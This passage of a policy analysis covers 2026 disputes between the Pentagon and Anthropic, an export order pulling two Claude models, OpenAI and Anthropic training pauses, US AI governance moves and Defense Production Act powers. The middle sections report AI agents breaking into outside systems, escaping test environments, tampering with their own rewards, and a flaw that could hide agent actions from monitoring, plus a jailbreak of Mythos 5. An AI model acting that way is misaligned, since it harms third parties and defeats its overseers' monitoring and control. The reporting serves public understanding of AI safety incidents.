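The agreements of about 1 May covered models and services, so some of the eight companies may have supplied something other than a rival to Claude. Harris and Cho name only xAI and Google. About nine weeks after the break, the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with at least three frontier developers other than Anthropic, including OpenAI. Installing and authorizing their models took longer than signing the agreements.

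*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes Michael's progress report to journalists at a defense industry conference. He said that all the work on Palantir's software, including Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago". This work was probably the hardest to do without, because commanders use Maven to run operations. By his figures, the Pentagon needed about seven months and missed its own deadline by a few weeks at most, if the remaining work moved on time. He did not say what the 90% measured, so the remaining 10% could have been a few minor tools or one important system.

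### Claude in the war with Iran

The military was fighting a war for part of that time, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military was less specific in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, confirming that it used AI and saying that humans made the final decisions. Neither account establishes how much operations depended on Claude or which decisions it influenced.

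The government therefore used the war to justify excluding Anthropic without notice while its forces were using Claude to fight that war. Anthropic made a similar point in court, objecting that the Pentagon wanted Claude for six more months but would not let other contractors use it. The government's positions can be partly reconciled, because removing a working system in the first week of a war could be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months, even if officials sincerely distrusted the supplier. It is harder to explain why they needed to skip a 30-day notice period before a six-month phase-out. Anthropic's objection did not persuade the D.C. Circuit majority, which described the continuing work with the company as limited.

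One Pentagon agency may have begun using a new Anthropic model during the phase-out. According to April news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was dealing with it. Lin took this collaboration as further evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

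### What the change disrupted

Michael said that the move had "been great". He said troops using Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was defending his own policy and offered no test results, but the claim is believable because frontier models had improved a good deal between February and September. He also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic.

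An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less impressed with the unclassified tools. The official pays for Claude at home and said it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of the gap arose because GenAI.mil users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the replacement models were worse, and it does not cover the classified networks.

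The disruption to contractors is better documented. Trade associations told Lin about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner with an annual contract worth millions of dollars moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency, to a competitor's model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. These accounts come from Anthropic and its supporters, but the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude before the March injunction.

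The damage is hard to see in Anthropic's overall figures. Harris and Cho report that its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. On 19 November the company listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That could be true, since a company growing this fast can lose billions in sales and still triple its revenue. Still, the appeals judges' description of the harm as contained looks reasonable in hindsight, at least for a company with so many other customers.

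### Where the developers stood by December

OpenAI published a statement of national security principles on 8 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes it as saying that the company's contracts with the Pentagon do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI announced the same three limits in February, but the contract text it published then made the limit on autonomous weapons depend on existing rules. Unless OpenAI has since negotiated stricter terms, the July statement described a conditional promise as an absolute one.

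OpenAI also wrote that companies like it should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", which is close to the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic. OpenAI said it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but in late November Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question which uses OpenAI meant. Congress could put such limits in its annual defense authorization act, and they would bind the Pentagon no matter which developer it bought from. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives in national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

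Anthropic expanded its civilian government business while the military was removing its products. Under an agreement with GSA announced on 27 October, public bodies get a 40% discount on Claude and pay for what they use, with no minimum. The offer covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments. An earlier offer gave federal agencies access for $1 per user. According to Business Today, Anthropic claims that about 500 government organizations now use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified those figures, and the February baseline may have been low because many agencies switched Claude off at the end of that month. Relations with the White House had also improved enough for Trump to host Amodei for dinner in September.

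The Pentagon did not change its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and cited the appeals court's ruling. He said Anthropic's terms of service prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader limits than the two exceptions over which the talks had failed. He may have been describing the company's standard terms, since Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon.

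When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities", supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses.

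## June to December 2026: halts in AI development and the government's response

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days. Between July and October, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily suspended part of their training. These events come closest so far to testing whether defense suppliers can stop, but every halt was short, none covered all of a company's development, and only the June order took a working product away from users.

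### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was generally available and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was available to far fewer customers.

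The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. A developer usually doesn't know its users' nationality, and Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the problem is worse when customers build a model into their own software. A request may then come from an automated program or an internal tool that foreign staff share. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

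Mondaq describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. RANE (2026) wrote that the order reportedly came after Amazon gave the Trump administration a report on a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House feared that China might use it.

Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique expose a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and said other public models could find them too. It also said that the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards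 before the launch, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's word that the flaw was minor.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. It had not asked for such a power when it advised the White House on the AI Action Plan in March 2025.

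The government partly reversed the order on 26 June by letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

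The government ordered Anthropic to halt deployment but not training, though excluding foreign employees from the models may have slowed its research. The order relied on export law and did not require a defense contract. The Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems at the time.

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". This counts as a developer's pause because the government did not order it, although OpenAI had just seen how quickly Commerce could act against a competitor.

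### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an order on testing that took a much gentler approach. He had put off an earlier version in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The final text, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

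1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
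4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defenses.

None of these steps includes a decision on whether the developer may release the model. The developer could launch a model on schedule even if tests showed alarming capabilities, or could skip the tests altogether. Trump stated that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as a continuation of the government's largely voluntary approach. It also notes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protecting AI and computer systems from attack.

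Trump's order is meant more to prepare defenders for dangerous models than to delay the models, although 30 days of early access would give the defenders some time. Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of the Pentagon's systems. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The order gives the military a central role in the testing, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The NSA's director would be among the first officials to learn that a new model was unusually dangerous, and he works for a department that wants the latest models within 30 days of release.

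The promise not to require licenses did not affect Commerce's export powers. At the end of June, developers faced a voluntary process that could not stop a model, but Commerce could still use its export powers to remove one from the market in an evening, with no published standard for doing so.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

The first large pauses by developers followed an incident in July, when some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

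It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks, often while using software tools, so it can do real damage before its release.

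Meanwhile, OpenAI had found that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

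The largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold for more than two weeks. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued throughout, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products did too. OpenAI reported no halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

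OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the monitoring flags a likely serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This made short pauses part of OpenAI's routine, at least for individual training runs.

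On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In one test, OpenAI checked whether models would attack nearby systems when they couldn't solve a hacking task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures from simulations, and the company had a conflict of interest in judging a model it wanted to release. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

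### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite position, saying in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

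Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Fortune described it as the second leading developer to do so (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during another test.

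Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with their tools and scoring) for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software.

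An experiment gave Anthropic reason to focus on these environments. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the view that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. It does not prove that cheating in training caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says other causes are likely too.

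Anthropic had already slowed down once that year, before any public incident. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. In a separate security effort that also began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. No written rule required these steps, and in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

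### OpenAI's September pause has ended

On 20 September OpenAI began a second pause, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

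During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open source software and errors in OpenAI's services, which let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access before restarting.

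Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

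The table lists the main halts from June to October.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, to comply with a Commerce order | 12 to 30 June | Controls lifted; access restored from 1 July |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | OpenAI | Two weeks in July and August | Resumed, with some workloads held back |
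| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning environments | Anthropic | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |

### Whether the halts affected the Pentagon

In their posts about these halts, OpenAI and Anthropic mention no objection from the Pentagon, no request for an exemption and no loss of military service. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because companies have little reason to publish a customer's complaint and much of the military's use is classified. Axios reported one official reaction in August, a neutral statement by a White House official that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra.

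The Pentagon also had little to object to. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on future models, and the copies already running on military networks did not depend on that work. OpenAI's September pause overlapped with the last days of the Pentagon's move away from Claude, which the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, hoped to finish by 30 September. But the move relied on models that OpenAI and others had already released.

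The June order is the most likely case of lost service, because Anthropic said it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The NSA had reportedly begun deploying an earlier Mythos model in April. Anthropic's earlier models stayed available, so the NSA may have lost nothing. If it did lose access to a newer model, the cause was an order from another part of the government.

### Calls for a common pace

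By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic responded that pacing within a company means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. It said pacing across the industry means preventing competitors from pushing each other to cut corners, which requires government and industry to work together. The company wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. It may have specified "lawful" because competitors that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law.

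Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposal on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) summarizes its three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside the developers;
- coordination across the industry on the pace of progress;
- global cooperation.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

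Evaluators would not slow development, but they could tell outsiders whether a company had kept its promise to pause, which is hard to judge from the company's own posts. Industry coordination would amount to several developers pausing at once, and any of them could leave unless a government enforced the arrangement. An agreed pause becomes possible only at Amodei's last step, cooperation between states, and only if that cooperation extends to a halt.

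Anthropic later gave a technical reason to want more time when it reviewed the summer's incidents. It admitted that its pre-release tests had not indicated such severe misalignment (behavior its developers did not intend). It said reliable testing for the most worrying behavior was still difficult and called for a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of development.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

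Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected new guardrails for AI. He wrote the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

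He said this the day after his government announced new talks with China. Following a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States said the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

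A channel for incidents could help if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Two governments can want such a channel while both develop AI as fast as possible. Negotiators would need this kind of contact before they could agree on a pause, but the announced arrangements do not limit what either country's developers may train.

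Trump met AI executives on 29 September and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026).

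The auditor is probably the accord's most useful element for a later pause, because they could give a company's board evidence that a model is unsafe. The company would still decide whether to stop. OpenAI signed the accord nine days into its September pause and restarted training two days later, so signing did not require it to end or extend the pause.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He had recently ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, so the term does not mean that AI has crossed a technical threshold. Trump said in a post quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* that the task force would ensure that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It is also to consult consumers,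 religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Security officials have a large role in the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members, according to the charter as reported by Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. During the dispute with Anthropic, Michael said that no company would remove software the Pentagon used until the department had a replacement. He will now help advise the president on how the whole government should treat AI developers.

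The task force has 120 days to report to Trump. Its remit covers:

- risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture and water;
- cybersecurity and biological threats;
- standards for advanced models;
- civil liberties;
- the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

The charter also proposes asking whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. This requirement would restore some of the information officials lost in January 2025, when Trump revoked the requirement to report the largest training runs. Officials would learn when something had gone wrong, but not necessarily what a company was about to train.

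Clayton has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and has cited the risk management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Bank regulators can restrict a bank's business when its controls fail, so the comparison leaves room for measures stronger than advice. But Clayton also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Anyone with that concern will find it harder to recommend a halt.

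The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to organize its AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force's founding memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The department will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

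Clayton's report is due about 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement. Congress will have changed by then, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies' conduct. Two House Democrats have already criticized the presidential task force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

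## Do contracts and legal powers make it harder for a developer to stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended part of their training in 2026 and resumed most of it within weeks. The Pentagon apparently lost nothing, so these halts were an easy test of whether defense ties make it harder to stop. A developer that stopped for a year, or withdrew a model the military was using, might lose revenue, face a legal order, or find that its own staff and rules had changed in ways that made stopping harder.

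### What defense revenue is worth to a developer

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. The company's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Harris and Cho report that the rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The contract's largest possible share was therefore:

- $100 million ÷ $9 billion ≈ 1.1% at the end of 2025
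- $100 million ÷ $47 billion ≈ 0.2% in May 2026

The actual share was probably far smaller. The latest public record shows only about $2 million committed to Anthropic, or $1 million a year, which is about 0.01% of its revenue rate at the end of 2025. Even $500 million a year, roughly what Anthropic had hoped to earn from the whole public sector, would have been about 1% of the May figure.

A halt in training would not put this money at risk immediately, because the Pentagon pays for models that already exist. The greater risk would be private customers moving to a competitor's newer model, and that risk would exist even if Anthropic had never sold anything to the military. In February 2026 the company chose to lose its Pentagon work rather than drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. That decision was not about a pause, but it suggests that the Pentagon cannot dictate company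 policy through a contract of this size.

The government can threaten a developer with much more than the loss of its contract, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did with his wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Harris and Cho point out that a serious loss of revenue or investment could make it difficult for Anthropic to keep developing models. Punishing a developer for pausing might therefore prolong its pause, though the threat of punishment could still deter executives from pausing in the first place.

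Developers also need land, electricity and permits for data centers. On 30 September 2026, Senate negotiators unveiled a bill that would set a two-year deadline for full environmental reviews and make data centers pay for the power transmission they require, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A company planning to spend billions on construction has good reason to stay friendly with Washington. But no public evidence shows that officials have made a permit or power connection depend on a company's defense work, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

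### The Pentagon's 2027 budget request

Defense revenue could become much more important if Congress funds what the Pentagon asked for in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total request for fiscal 2027 at $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before. The parts that concern AI and autonomy include:

- $58.5 billion for AI and the systems that connect commanders across the services, of which $46 billion would go to a multiyear "sovereign AI arsenal", as MeriTalk reported;
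- $54.6 billion for DAWG, an office that tests and develops autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026);
- $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a program with no earlier funding, described in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

Some of these figures may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and they shouldn't be treated as income for frontier developers. A defense official told DefenseScoop (2026) that all the money for drones and defenses against them would go into existing systems and technology. A "sovereign" arsenal suggests chips and data centers that the Pentagon controls, which would benefit hardware suppliers first.

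The published figures do not show what frontier developers would receive, but the requests are still large enough for a small share to matter. If, for illustration, a tenth of the $58.5 billion were divided equally among five developers, each would get about $1.2 billion. That would be about 12 times the yearly maximum under the 2025 agreement, but only 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue rate in May.

Congress had not approved most of this money by late autumn. Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the base budget. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within $350 billion of mandatory funds, which are separate from the annual spending bills. The Pentagon was counting on a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority, for at least some of these funds, including all $4.2 billion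 for AI infrastructure. On 29 October, Legal 500 still described such a bill as only a possibility, and it will be harder to pass once the new Democratic majorities take their seats in January.

Until 11 December, the government was running on a stopgap law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explains that the law held most programs at their 2026 levels and barred the Pentagon from starting new production. The Pentagon's request is good evidence of what it wanted to buy and of the market developers could see ahead, but it does not show that developers already relied on the money.

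### What the military loses when a developer stops

If a developer halted training, the models the military has already installed would keep running, but the harm to the military would grow with time. After a month, its newest model would be a month older than planned. After a year, its models might no longer find the software flaws that a foreign rival's model could exploit. Hegseth has demanded new models within 30 days of release, so the Pentagon would probably notice the delay well before then.

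Withdrawing a model would disrupt the military much sooner. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move most of its classified work off Claude, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that no company would remove software until there was an alternative. This is the best evidence that military dependence can make it harder for a developer to withdraw a model, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic could have stopped training.

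The Pentagon has since turned to more suppliers, which should make it easier for one developer to leave but also means that its departure would do less to slow military AI. Officials would presumably resist a joint withdrawal by all the developers much harder than they resisted losing Claude.

Contracts could reduce this problem. A developer could promise to leave its installed models running during a pause and hand over the documents needed to maintain them, while keeping the right to stop training or releasing new ones. Amodei's offer in February to support the military while it switched suppliers was a limited version of this. Such a promise would not help if the installed model itself were dangerous, because the developer would then need to withdraw it.

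### What the Defense Production Act can require

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which presidents have used in many civilian emergencies. The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) mentions orders that kept electricity and gas flowing to California utilities, gave priority to contracts for food and bottled water after Hurricane Maria, and sped up the production of baby formula in 2022. In these cases the government wanted companies to supply more of a familiar product, or to supply it sooner.

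The compulsory powers are in Title I of the act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several things a president can do with them:

- **Put government orders first.** A developer would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
- **Make a company accept a contract.** The president can require acceptance and performance from anyone he finds capable of doing the work.
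- **Allocate goods, services and facilities.** He can do this "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper this way. Presidents have rarely used the power since.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, then considers how these powers would apply to an AI model. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's limits on use, it could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Federal regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favors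 the government. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a fundamentally different system whose behavior is hard to predict. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

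Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Some federal agencies believe they can force companies to accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly in the law. The Supreme Court has also grown skeptical of officials who claim vast authority under ambiguous statutes. Forced retraining might violate the First Amendment if choosing how to train a model counts as expression, which courts have not settled either.

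The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, saying Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on a much older and more general law than the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would be in a stronger position under that Act.

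These arguments concern the dispute over Claude's use, but they can be applied to a pause.

| Possible demand | Government's position | Developer's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model on sale | Strong; this is the act's routine use | Few objections if the usual terms apply |
| Continued supply of a model the developer wants to withdraw | Fairly strong while other customers still have it | It no longer supplies the product, if it has withdrawn it from everyone |
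| Delivery of a finished model the developer has not released | Disputed | It has never supplied the product |
| Training of a new model | Weak, though the reference to developing technology helps | The product does not exist; compelled training may breach the First Amendment |

The government's position is weakest where a developer has stopped training. A company can obey an order to hand over an existing model by copying files, but building the next one takes researchers, who can resign or work without enthusiasm. The government also lacks legal precedent, according to Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who told the Associated Press that no government had used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

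A developer would still take a formal order seriously, since refusing one can be a crime. Bullock expects that a company would obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. Baker observes that officials sometimes get what they want through consultation, without issuing an order, because both sides know that officials have the power to issue one.

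Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped it in favor of the supply chain designation, according to Lawfare. This failure became public, but a developer that complied with a private threat would have little reason to disclose it, so the public record probably makes the act look less effective than it is.

The law might change. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the current rules. Before using Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the need cannot be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. He would struggle to make these findings about one developer's model while competitors sold similar ones, but it would be easier if every developer had stopped.

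A House bill would further limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The limit would be modest because the president declares national emergencies himself. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected more directly to the threat against Anthropic. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), they warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support.

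Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for the stopgap law, moved the date to 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the final law extended. The power that most worries people who want developers to be free to pause therefore depended on another vote in Congress at the end of 2026 to stay in force.

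### How the same powers could stop a developer

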